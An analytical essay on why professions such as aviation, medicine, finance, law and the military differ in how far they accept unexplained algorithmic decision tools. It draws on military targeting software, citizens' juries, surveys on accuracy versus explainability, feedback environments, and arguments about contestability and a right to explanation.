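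Defenders of unexplained advice can point out that commanders are legally judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time and need not be certain. Commanders already rely on informants and intelligence summaries whose reasoning they cannot fully trace. Developers can test software on thousands of known cases, which is rarely possible with an informant. The US government has also argued in UN talks that automation can improve accuracy and reduce civilian casualties.

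Human analysts make terrible mistakes too. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after analysts had followed a car for hours and concluded that its driver was a terrorist. An Air Force investigation found that confirmation bias and poor communication contributed to the error. Requiring human reasons would not have prevented the strike, because the analysts had reasons for it that turned out to be wrong.

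A low average error rate doesn't show that a commander has taken feasible precautions in a particular case. If a target's rating depends mostly on a phone, an analyst who knows this can check who is using the phone now. Without the reason, the analyst has to repeat the whole investigation or trust the rating. An explanation is useful because it shows the analyst what to check, even if it isn't enough to justify the attack.

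The time available limits how much checking is feasible. A Patriot crew facing a missile may have a minute at most, but an army choosing whether to attack someone at home often has longer. Checking 37,000 people takes about 206 hours of work at 20 seconds each, and 37,000 hours at one hour each, which 100 analysts could finish in 37 ten-hour days. One of Abraham's sources said there was no time in war to investigate every target. Time is short partly because commanders want so many targets, and they can choose to attack fewer.

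A rating of how likely someone is to be a militant is not enough to judge proportionality, because it does not measure how much their death would help the attacker. Commanders also need to estimate how many civilians are present. Abraham's sources said that software made this estimate from the number of people who lived in a building before the war, reduced by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had left. If half had left, it counted five people in a house that normally held ten. The estimate could be right on average and still be far too low for a house where several displaced families were sheltering. The IDF said it used various methods to make its assessments as accurate as possible.

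### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, wants a new treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2021 it called for a ban on weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on autonomous weapons that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons under strict limits, such as attacking only objects that are military by nature, operating only for a limited time and in places without civilians, and letting people supervise them and switch them off.

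Many missile defences could fit within these limits. Lavender would not be an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition if officers decided whether to attack, but the ICRC also argues that software advising them should support human judgement and not replace it. Human Rights Watch cites the ICRC's warnings that people may rely on such tools too much, and that a faster pace of war may leave less time for scrutiny.

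Critics of a ban reply that a predictable weapon can be less accurate than an unpredictable one, and that testing is the best way to find out which does less harm. London makes a similar argument about medicine, but it is weaker for weapons because hospitals can run trials that measure patients' health, while armies have few independent tests of whether targeting software protects civilians.

### Directive 3000.09 and changes to a model

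US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, governs autonomy in weapons. OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon still cited the 2023 version. The directive requires weapon designs that allow commanders and operators to use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

Developers must verify and test weapons under realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt. The technology and data sources they use must be ones that relevant personnel can audit and explain. Trained operators must also be able to readily understand the controls. The personnel who audit and explain the system may be engineers or testers, so a commander need not receive reasons for each output. Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before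 use. Some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against urgent or massed attacks are exempt from this review, as long as they target objects and not people.

The directive covers weapons, so it does not clearly apply to separate software that only recommends targets. That leaves a gap in the rules for tools such as Maven, although humanitarian law and other Pentagon AI policies still apply to their use.

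The directive also requires new tests after software changes. Retesting is harder when a supplier controls the model, as a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic showed. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026, a US appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

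A buyer's test results apply only to the version it tested. An expert can compare the old and new code of ordinary software, but when a large neural network is updated, the buyer can detect that the weights have changed and still may not be able to work out what the change will do. The buyer can insist on a fixed version and repeat its tests before accepting an update, but it may still have to trust the supplier about behaviour that the tests don't cover.

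### The United Nations talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful weapons. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement. The group's mandate ran until the treaty's review conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026. The members decide by consensus, so one country can block a binding treaty. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for further talks in the UN General Assembly, while Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

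The group's 2025 draft defined autonomous weapons as systems that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention in those tasks. A treaty with that definition would cover some missile defences but not software that leaves the decision to an officer, even if the officer spends only 20 seconds on it. In December 2024, the General Assembly adopted a separate, non-binding resolution on military AI more broadly.

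## Studies that compare fields directly

Aviation, medicine, finance, law and the armed forces differ in so many ways that case studies alone can't show why one accepts an opaque tool and another resists it. Missile defence and target selection, for example, differ in the time available, the quality of the feedback and what the software has to recognise. A few researchers tried to keep the tool the same and change only the field. Most questioned members of the public, but one watched professionals at work.

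### The citizens' juries of 2019

Two citizens' juries met in early 2019, in Coventry and Manchester, to consider whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that made them less accurate. The jurors, who were members of the public, spent several days hearing evidence and discussing the question before giving their judgement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and a research centre for patient safety commissioned the juries. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account.

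The organisers picked 18 people for each jury from 451 applicants. The jurors roughly matched England's population in age, gender, ethnicity and education, and in how comfortable they felt with automated decisions. Each jury sat for five days. On the first two, jurors learned about AI and data protection law, and heard one expert argue for putting accuracy first and another for putting explanations first. They spent the next two days on four scenarios and the last day on general questions.

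In every scenario, jurors chose between the same three imaginary systems:

| System | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A, an expert system | 75%, worse than human experts | Full: people can trace the reasoning from start to end |
| B, a random forest (many decision trees combined) | 85%, about as good as human experts | Partial: people know which factors matter, but not how |
| C, a deep neural network | 95%, better than human experts | None |

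Two scenarios came from the health service: diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients. In the others, a company shortlisted job applicants, and a police force chose which offenders to send to a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecuting them. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

| Scenario | System A | System B | System C | Thought an explanation was at least fairly important |
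|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0% | 14% | 86% | 28% |
| Kidney transplants | 3% | 6% | 92% | 36% |
| Recruitment | 19% | 56% | 25% | 67% |
| Criminal justice | 42% | 36% | 22% | 72% |

Jurors who chose the most accurate system for stroke said it would save lives and that good treatment depends on a correct diagnosis. For kidneys, they thought better matching would waste fewer organs and spare patients a failed transplant. In one discussion, jurors said that "when you win the lottery you just need to know that you won".

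That comparison suits the patient who gets the kidney, but another patient stays on the waiting list and might well want to know why, just as a rejected job applicant would. One juror worried that the data would favour people who were already healthier. But jurors mostly discussed the successful patient in the kidney scenario and the unsuccessful applicant in the recruitment scenario, which may account for some of the difference in their votes.

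In recruitment, jurors cared less about accuracy because they doubted there was a single best person for a job. They wanted applicants to learn what to improve. They argued most passionately about criminal justice, where they hoped an explanation would show offenders what to change and help people spot bias. Some thought a computer could remove the bias of individual police officers. Others doubted it could judge something as abstract as a person's potential to reoffend, and one said accuracy mattered less because the data were so subjective. Jurors who thought this way may not have believed the 95% figure, so their votes could reflect doubts about validation as well as a wish for reasons.

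*Project explAIn* (2019), an interim report by the ICO on the juries, found that on the last day no juror concluded that AI systems should explain themselves in every context. Only one thought an AI system should give an explanation where a human normally wouldn't. Jurors seem to have expected roughly the same from software as from people.

### How much weight the votes can bear

Thirty-six people are too few to measure public opinion closely, but chance probably doesn't explain the large gap between health care and criminal justice. If the jurors had voted independently, the 95% confidence interval for the share choosing System C would run from about 78% to 97% for kidney transplants and from about 12% to 38% for criminal justice. But they had spent days talking to one another, so their votes carry less information than 36 independent votes would. In the recruitment scenario, Manchester's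 jurors split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose System B.

The organisers invented the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice. Choosing System A over System C meant accepting 25 mistakes in every 100 cases instead of five, but a real tool might be explainable without losing so much accuracy. Caruana's readable pneumonia model, for instance, lost little or none, and the ICO acknowledged that some experts consider the trade-off artificial. Jurors would have had little reason to turn down an explanation if it didn't make the system less accurate.

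The witnesses also differed between scenarios. In the healthcare scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two, they heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruitment staff. Van der Veer and colleagues accept that this may have affected the votes. A kidney patient has reason to want the best match, while a doctor who had to act on an unexplained match might have stressed other things.

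A conference paper by McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, reanalysed the juries using the concept of ambivalence. McGrath added some measures, considered other forms of explanation and argued that the findings might have been different. The votes give this some support. In the kidney scenario, 13 jurors thought it at least fairly important for a person to receive an explanation, but only three chose a system that offered one, so at least ten gave up something they valued.

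The participants might have had to give up less if the organisers had offered other kinds of information. The ICO suggested that people who can't follow an explanation may still want to know how someone checked that a system is safe. None of the three options paired an unexplained system with a detailed record of its tests.

Juries run by the RSA, a British charity, suggest that the public's main worry varies by field and isn't always a lack of explanations. According to the RSA's *Public services need citizen engagement on AI*, jurors wanted human oversight of police stop-and-search decisions and feared a lack of empathy in health care. In recruitment, they worried about a lack of explanations and wanted an outside body to audit employers' systems.

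### Stakes, scarcity and accuracy

The psychologists Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) put similar questions to a total of 2,475 people in the United States and Britain across seven studies, reported in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. In the first few studies, participants rated how important it was that people could understand an AI system, even an accurate one, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

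The average rating was about 3.7 in representative samples from both countries, but ratings varied a great deal between uses. In the first study, at least half the participants gave parole reviews the top rating, while the median for organising photographs was 2. In the representative samples, high-stakes uses scored about 1.5 points higher than low-stakes ones, and uses that allocate something scarce scored about 0.6 points higher than others. The first study found no clear difference between systems that made a decision and systems that only advised a person.

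Parole and photographs differ in ways besides their stakes, so the researchers next varied the stakes and scarcity within five uses: allocating vaccines, sending help after a hurricane, reviewing insurance claims, hiring, and choosing standby passengers for a flight. In the vaccine case, the flu could be mild or deadly and the vaccine plentiful or scarce. Participants again wanted interpretability more when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce.

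Better accuracy had only a slight effect on how much people cared about explanations, which suggests that doubt about whether a system worked was not their main reason for wanting them. When another group rated systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% accurate, its average rating for interpretability was at least 3.72 at every level.

When participants had to trade interpretability against accuracy, they moved a slider between a completely accurate system that nobody could explain and a completely explainable one that was not at all accurate. On average they favored accuracy, by about a quarter of a standard deviation from the neutral point. They favored it more when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, the same conditions that had made them value interpretability more when they did not have to choose.

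The two results are compatible. A deadly flu gives people more reason to want an explanation and more reason to want the right answer, and the second seems to have increased more. But the effects were small, as the table shows. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Study design | People | Effect of high stakes | Effect of scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
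| Rated the importance of interpretability; saw every version | 84 | $d=0.33$ towards interpretability | $d=0.19$ towards interpretability |
| Traded interpretability for accuracy; saw every version | 112 | $d=0.12$ towards accuracy | $d=0.09$ towards accuracy |
| Traded interpretability for accuracy; saw one version of each use | 1,344 | $d=0.06$ towards accuracy | $d=0.03$ towards accuracy |

An effect of 0.06 is barely noticeable. A person picked at random from the high-stakes group would lean further towards accuracy than one picked from the low-stakes group only about 52% of the time. In a further experiment, the researchers did not mention that stakes and scarcity could vary, and the effect of scarcity was no longer statistically significant. People seem to respond to these factors mainly when they can compare cases.

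Nussberger and colleagues also caution that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound more attractive. The slider's extremes may have had a similar effect, since few people would want a system that is perfectly explainable but not at all accurate.

These findings do little to explain the juries' votes. Jurors voted very differently on strokes and criminal charges, though both involve high stakes, and on kidneys and jobs, though both are scarce. Something else about the fields must have mattered, such as whether people can use an explanation to change the outcome next time.

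### Choosing a system for an organisation

*Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (Hunsicker, König and Langer, 2025) asked 468 people recruited online to imagine choosing a system for an organisation. Each person considered one of four tasks: predicting an eye disease, shortlisting job applicants, scoring loan applicants or selecting offenders for rehabilitation. The three systems had the same levels of accuracy and explanation as those in the juries.

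Half the participants read how often each system was right (75%, 85% or 95%), and the others read how often it was wrong (25%, 15% or 5%). The researchers expected people who read about errors to favour the most accurate system, but the wording had no clear effect on which system people chose. However, people who read about accuracy rated their chosen system as slightly more competent and trusted it slightly more, by a little under 0.2 points on a five-point scale. A supplier could therefore gain some trust just by reporting accuracy instead of error rates.

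The field affected people's choices. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were about 1.9 times as high in medicine as in hiring or lending, and about 1.7 times as high as in criminal justice. The study's statistical model implies that about 41% of people would choose the most accurate system in medicine and about 27% in hiring, if they read about errors and did not have to justify their choice. The same pattern was much stronger among the jurors, where the share was 86% or 92% in the medical scenarios and 25% in recruitment.

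Jurors had heard days of evidence, whereas the online study took about seven minutes. The medical tasks also differed in urgency, since doctors have to treat a stroke immediately but have time to ask questions about a prediction of future eye disease. Field, wording and accountability together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices, so most of the disagreement was between people who had considered the same field. People more inclined to trust technology tended to choose accuracy, while those who liked exploring how it works tended to choose transparency.

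The researchers also told some participants that they alone were responsible for the choice and would have to justify it. This seemed to make them favour accuracy more, but the effect depended on which participants the researchers excluded from the analysis. Even a firm result would be weak evidence about doctors or judges, because participants expected to defend the purchase of a system and not its output in a particular case.

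### Algorithms in newsrooms and courts

Angèle Christin, who studies communication at Stanford University, observed what professionals did with algorithms they already had, whereas surveys record what people think they would want (Stanford News, *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice*, 2017). She studied five newsrooms in Paris and New York between 2011 and 2015, then four criminal courts, one French and three American. She interviewed journalists, judges, lawyers and probation officers, among others.

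The newsrooms used programs such as Chartbeat, which counts an article's visitors and measures how long they spend reading it. Many courts had software that estimated defendants' risk of reoffending or missing a hearing. Managers in both fields liked to describe their organisations as modern and "data-driven", but many of the people who were supposed to use the tools didn't use them. Some journalists avoided the figures on principle, and one found them stressful. Many judges and prosecutors ignored the risk scores. Court staff often doubted tools made by for-profit companies, and one former prosecutor preferred to look at "actual behaviors".

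A court can therefore buy a risk tool, and its managers can praise it in public, without judges changing how they work. Counting the courts that own such tools would overstate how far judges accept them.

Christin's comparison also suggests that professionals resist these tools for reasons besides opacity. Some risk scores, such as COMPAS, come from secret formulas, but anyone can understand a count of readers, and journalists still avoided it. In later fieldwork in a US police department and a criminal court, described in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, Brayne and Christin found that police and legal professionals resented predictive algorithms because they feared losing their skills and being watched more closely by managers. Some responded by stalling, and some by obscuring the data.

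*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that criminal court judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored the recommendations of a sentencing tool introduced in 2020. A state commission developed the tool and published the points it gives for each factor, so commercial secrecy can't explain why the judges ignored it.

Fieldwork at a handful of sites can show that professionals may reject a tool for reasons that explaining its outputs would not address, but it can't establish how common such behaviour is.

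### Practitioners in more than one profession

No survey or experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have put the same question about opaque tools to practitioners in two or more professions. The closest is an interview study, *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025). Its 16 participants worked in journalism, law, medicine or public health and welfare in the United States, or were researchers who knew that work closely. The researchers found some candidates through the candidates' own articles about using AI, so the participants may have had stronger views than their colleagues. Interviews like these, with an average of four people per field, can reveal reasons but can't measure how much professions differ. Other recent studies cover only one field, such as *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), which reports 20 interviews about finance.

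Experience may matter as much as profession. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) reports that, among workers who kept the final say over a decision, experts wanted a brief signal that would quickly support or challenge their judgement, while less experienced workers wanted fuller reasons that they could learn from. If a survey compared senior doctors with junior loan officers, readers could easily mistake an effect of experience for a difference between medicine and finance.

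There is some evidence that practitioners want explanations more than the public does. van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 doctors in which 88% preferred explainable AI. But the survey did not ask the doctors to give up any accuracy for an explanation, so its results aren't comparable with the jurors' votes. The researchers suggest that patients are used to relying on someone else's judgement, whereas an unexplained tool would change a doctor's own role. Doctors may also have to answer for the result. When the ICO discussed the juries with data scientists, executives and lawyers, some thought a doctor might need an explanation more than the patient.

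However, in an exploratory experiment, Nussberger and colleagues found no difference between people who took the perspective of an affected patient and people who took that of the person responsible. This is weak evidence about people who actually hold that responsibility, because participants in an online study don't risk a lawsuit or a patient's life.

Practitioners may also prefer tools other than the ones that help them. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran a field study at a multinational fashion company and argued, in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, that people may perform worse with an interpretable algorithm.

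The juries and online experiments are therefore better evidence about the people affected by decisions than about practitioners. They suggest that requiring explanations everywhere would not match what the public wants, but they can't show whether a judge or a loan officer would trust an unexplained score. None of the studies covered pilots or military commanders. A fairer test would offer practitioners in several professions the same choice between a more accurate tool and a more understandable one, then observe how they used the tool they chose.

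## How far feedback, challenge and rights explain the differences

Nobody has yet given the same unexplained tool to pilots, doctors, bankers, judges and commanders, so the next best test of the three proposed causes is to compare the tools these professions already use. In the table, an opponent is someone who gains if the output is wrong. The last column covers both official rules and actual practice, which often differ.

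| Tool | Outcome feedback | Can an opponent test the output? | Must anyone give the decision subject reasons? | How much opacity people accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision alerts | Fast and fairly complete for the industry, but about one alert a decade for each pilot | No | No | Rules require pilots to obey, but many respond late or weakly |
| MCAS on the 737 MAX | Very little until two crashes | No | No | Pilots and regulators rejected Boeing's silence about it |
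| AI reading of mammograms | Slow, but nearly complete in a trial | Only in a lawsuit | Not for the score | High, with a radiologist deciding |
| Epic sepsis alert | Within days, but missed cases draw no attention | Only in a lawsuit | Not for the alert | Hundreds of hospitals adopted it; the FDA treats such alarms as medical devices |
| Trading models | Daily, though rare crashes may be missing | No | No | High, within limits on losses |
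| Credit models | Months or years, and none for refused applicants | Partly: applicants can dispute data and examiners can inspect models | Yes | Lenders may use complex models but must explain refusals |
| Document review | Within weeks, from samples of unread documents | Yes | No | High |
| COMPAS in sentencing | Years, and prison may alter the outcome | Partly: defendants can check the inputs but not the weights | For the sentence, not the score | Wisconsin allows it with warnings |
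| DNA mixture software | Good for known samples, rare for real cases | Yes, sometimes including the code | No, but defendants can challenge the evidence | Many courts admit it; defence lawyers resist it |
| Patriot missile defence | Minutes to days, fairly complete | No | No | High, with closer control since 2003 |
| Target selection in Gaza | Sparse, and often drawn from the original intelligence | No | No | Officers describe heavy reliance, the IDF denies it and human rights groups object |

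Many of these tools are well known because they worked unusually well or failed badly, so counting the rows that fit a cause would prove little. But a cause that fails to fit several rows can't be the whole explanation.

### The task and the profession

Finance, law and the armed forces each accept one opaque tool and restrict or dispute another, so a profession's general attitude to technology does not by itself decide how much opacity it tolerates. Bankers treat trading models differently from credit models, and lawyers are less wary of document review software than of DNA software.

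Similar tasks also get similar treatment in different professions. Document review and mammogram reading both involve ranking items by how much attention they deserve. People can then look at the items themselves and later check those that ranked low. People demand more justification for credit scoring, sentencing and target selection, which all involve judging something about a person that nobody can observe at the time. The decision then affects what anyone finds out.

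Research on human experts also supports this. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman had documented errors of judgement throughout his career, while Klein had studied the successes of people such as firefighters. They agreed that professionals are usually skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, which they called "fractionated" expertise. Auditors, for example, may be good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

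A 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau listed occupations in which experts performed well or badly. Test pilots and photo interpreters performed well, while stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts performed badly. Doctors and nurses appeared on both lists. The difference between photo interpreters and intelligence analysts resembles the difference between recognising a tank in an image and deciding whether someone belongs to an armed group.

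These comparisons don't rule out an effect of profession, because lawyers search a company's emails while judges pass sentence, and traders answer to different regulators from lenders. The citizens' juries and the online experiment that followed them don't settle the question either, because the task changed whenever the field did.

### When feedback can replace reasons

Kahneman and Klein name two conditions for trusting an intuition. The setting must offer valid cues, meaning things a person can notice that are reliably linked to what happens next, and the person must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. A person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right.

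Skilled human intuition, like some decision tools, is opaque. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did, but at first could not say how. Researchers identified the cues by asking the nurses about particular incidents. Some of the cues were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. If a good record is reason enough to act on a nurse's hunch, it may also be reason enough to act on a tool's output.

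Poor feedback doesn't always favour relying on people. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared professionals' judgements with the results of statistical formulas or other mechanical methods, mostly in psychology and medicine. The mechanical methods did better in 63 studies and the professionals in eight, with no difference in the other 65. Kahneman and Klein think the methods' advantage comes from settings where the cues are weak. People have trouble finding weak cues and applying them consistently.

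A 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg shows how much consistency matters. He asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality tests, then built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

A lender with poor feedback must therefore choose between a model that is hard to check and a loan officer who may be even less reliable. Kahneman and Klein call the switch to algorithms in personal lending an "unequivocal improvement". That seems too confident, because lenders don't learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, but it helps to explain why lenders adopted scoring despite the poor feedback.

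Kahneman and Klein also list what an algorithm needs before it can replace human judgement, including a body of similar cases, an outcome that people can measure reliably, and conditions that are unlikely to change. Missile defence comes much closer to meeting these requirements than target selection does, partly because people change their behaviour during a war.

### Kind and wicked feedback

Feedback can also be plentiful and wrong. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if feedback is accurate and plentiful, and "wicked" if it is poor, misleading or missing. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century doctor in New York who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before other symptoms appeared. The doctor felt patients' tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease he predicted.

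Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, made the idea more precise. They compare the setting in which someone learns with the setting in which that person applies the lesson, and classify the ways the two can differ. They illustrate these with a manager who uses a test to choose job applicants. Four of their categories describe tools from the five professions well:

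| How the settings differ | The manager's problem | A tool with a similar problem |
|---|---|---|
| Only by chance (kind) | The test predicts performance imperfectly | Document review, checked with random samples |
| Some cases are missing from the learning setting (wicked) | Nobody sees how rejected applicants would have performed | Credit models |
| The learning setting includes cases that no longer arise (wicked) | The best candidates have stopped applying | Patriot, whose criteria covered missiles that Iraq was not known to have |
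| The decision affects the outcome (wicked) | New staff do well because they get good mentors | The pneumonia model, trained on asthma patients who had received intensive care |

A larger sample reduces errors due to chance. It may do nothing about the other three problems, because the extra cases can have the same gap or distortion.

Kindness is also different from predictability, and trading shows why this matters. Kahneman and Klein say that predicting the price of an individual stock is close to impossible, so on their account trading looks like a bad place to trust unexplained judgement. But a trading model can make money while being wrong nearly half the time. Suppose it makes even bets and wins 51% of them. After $n$ independent bets, chance alone gives the success rate a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. The model's advantage of 0.01 is two standard errors once

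$$\frac{2\times 0.5}{\sqrt{n}}=0.01,\quad\text{so } n=10{,}000.$$

A high-frequency firm could place that many bets within days and learn the result of each one. Trading is unpredictable, but it is a fairly kind learning environment, at least for strategies that don't hide rare losses. Repayment is probably easier to predict than stock prices, but lenders learn about it in a wicked environment. Hogarth and colleagues point out that predictions can be worse in a kind but very noisy environment than in some wicked ones. The professions' tolerance of opacity seems to correlate more with kindness than with predictability.

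The feedback explanation fits most of the cases in the table. Collision alerts, mammogram reading, trading, document review and missile defence have results that someone can check reasonably well, and people accept a good deal of opacity in all five. The clearest exception is the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which hospitals adopted before anyone outside the company had evaluated it.

Differences in tolerance may also cause differences in feedback, since feedback depends partly on how much effort a profession puts into getting it. Good feedback on AI mammogram reading exists because researchers already thought the tool promising enough to run a long trial. Israeli officers, by contrast, said their army stopped checking the results of some strikes to save time.

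### What it takes to overturn a decision

Lawyers accepted opaque tools for document review even though an opponent might challenge them, probably because both sides can argue about a sample of the unread documents. This suggests that the risk of challenge isn't the main reason professionals resist opaque tools. But in the patent case *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a judge rejected scores that an expert could not explain. Only money was at stake, so the case suggests that a challenge can create a demand for explanation even when nobody's liberty is at risk.

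*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as giving the person affected by a decision information they can use to demand that it be revoked. The information must be good enough to trigger a review, but it need not be good enough to overturn the decision. The paper focuses on fully automated decisions, because a person who has the final say may misuse a good score or correct a bad one.

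They also distinguish contesting a decision from recourse, which means finding out how to get a better decision next time. A rejected job applicant might learn that one more internship would have been enough. That helps if the decision was sound, but not if the employer rejected the applicant because of race. Contesting a decision often requires information about features that people can't easily change, such as race or age, which recourse leaves out.

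An employer could give true explanations that fail to reveal discrimination. Suppose a woman who is not white would have got an interview if she had been a white man, but not if only her race or only her sex had been different. Someone would have to test changing both together to find the discrimination. With $n$ yes-or-no features there are $2^n-1$ combinations of changes to test, or 1,023 for ten features. An employer that chooses which explanations to release can also leave out the damaging ones.

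Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that common explanation methods are too weak to overturn a decision even if people interpret them correctly. Suppose LIME, one such method, indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances. This apparent mistake may show that the model is inaccurate for some similar applications, but the model could still be right about this applicant.

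Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision by the decision-maker's own standards:

- **Wrong data:** the person's record contains an error, and correcting it changes the output.
- **Missing evidence:** a relevant fact that the model did not consider would change the decision. For example, a student accused of cheating might produce dated drafts.
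- **Conflicting models:** other models that the developers could just as reasonably have chosen reach a different decision about the same person.

None of these requires explaining how the model reached its output. To show that an error in the data mattered, a person needs to see the record and rerun the model with the correction. Glenn Rodríguez found an error in his COMPAS record but had no way to recalculate his score.

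Suppose a bank trains 100 equally well-supported models, of which 70 would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve. Given the applicant's data and the bank's own risk limit, 70 of the models are wrong if approval is the right decision, and 30 are wrong if refusal is. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant. This disagreement is a strong reason to review a refusal but a weaker reason to reverse it, since 70 models support it.

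An explanation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a successful challenge, though it can help someone decide what to look for. Huang and Grote would let people ask a model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to test alternative inputs, and argue that EU data protection law may already give them the right to do so.

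This helps to explain why lawyers in *Pickett* fought for the DNA software's source code rather than a simpler account of its result. But the threat of a challenge probably makes professionals more careful only when opponents can get the information they need. Sub-postmasters could contest the Horizon evidence in court, but they lacked the records that would have exposed its faults.

### The right to an explanation

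A profession might owe people reasons even if its tools were accurate and nobody planned to sue. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends this view in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). On her account, a right limits what decision-makers may do, and it must protect an important, widely shared interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives would, and impose only tolerable burdens.

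She calls this interest "informed self-advocacy", the ability to influence the rules, plan one's life around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. She illustrates it with Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns what crime he is accused of and so can neither obey the rules nor defend himself. In a real case, the Washington, D.C., school system used a complex proprietary model to help decide which teachers to fire. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

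Vredenburgh limits the right to hierarchical institutions that people can't reasonably avoid, including private ones that distribute important goods. This limit fits the table well. Most people need credit at some point, and nobody chooses to be a defendant. But a trading firm's counterparties agree to a price and don't need to know why the firm offered it, and a collision alert concerns an aircraft's path rather than a person.

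To limit the burden on decision-makers, Vredenburgh asks them for the general rules and the reasons behind them rather than a full account of each decision. General rules can be enough to expose a mistake. One of her examples is an Australian system that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading people's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. Averaging would make it look as if they had earned $1,000 every fortnight while claiming. If they were told the averaging rule, they could spot this error without knowing anything else about the software.

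People can sometimes challenge a decision without an explanation of it. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs in the United States in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected each time. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. That was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most people don't have a lawyer in the family and wouldn't have known what the score meant. This is a good reason to give people help, but the help could also come from an expert or an independent audit. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, go further and argue that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right.

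Rights explain the treatment of credit better than they explain any other row in the table. Bank supervisors and the law protecting applicants set different requirements for the same model, and the feedback is the same in both cases, so neither the model nor its feedback can explain the difference.

Military target selection fits this pattern less well. A strike threatens the right to life, but the attacker cannot explain it to someone it has killed, and warning them beforehand would defeat its purpose. The laws of war instead protect people by imposing duties on the attacker. People can therefore object to an opaque tool because of a serious threat to someone's rights, even if that person has no claim to an explanation.

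### The charge of a double standard

Human decisions can be opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics overestimate how transparent people are and so hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. A loan officer can explain a refusal by saying that the applicant's income was too low, and nobody asks what happened in the officer's brain. Zerilli and colleagues think an algorithm should have to give only the same sort of practical reason.

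A British Psychological Society research digest describes similar work that concluded we "delude ourselves" about how well we understand human decision-makers. The digest adds that the argument for leniency depends on algorithms being more accurate, which their users still have to show.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard of transparency for machines in some cases. Their main example is MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. Its behaviour can be explained in terms of practical reasons, by saying that it "believed" the aircraft's nose was too high and so "decided" to push it down. This explanation is accurate but omits that the software relied on a single sensor. Investigators needed an explanation of the design to find the fault.

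Günther and Kasirzadeh add that engineers can usually inspect an algorithm much more easily than anyone can inspect a brain, and can change it more easily. They argue that this control makes people more responsible for how algorithms behave, but accept that other considerations could outweigh this default, for instance if a higher standard kept a valuable but opaque tool out of use.

The MCAS example supports access for certifiers and investigators, but it is weak evidence that a pilot or a loan applicant should get more detailed reasons than a person would give. Both sides could therefore be right about the needs of different people.

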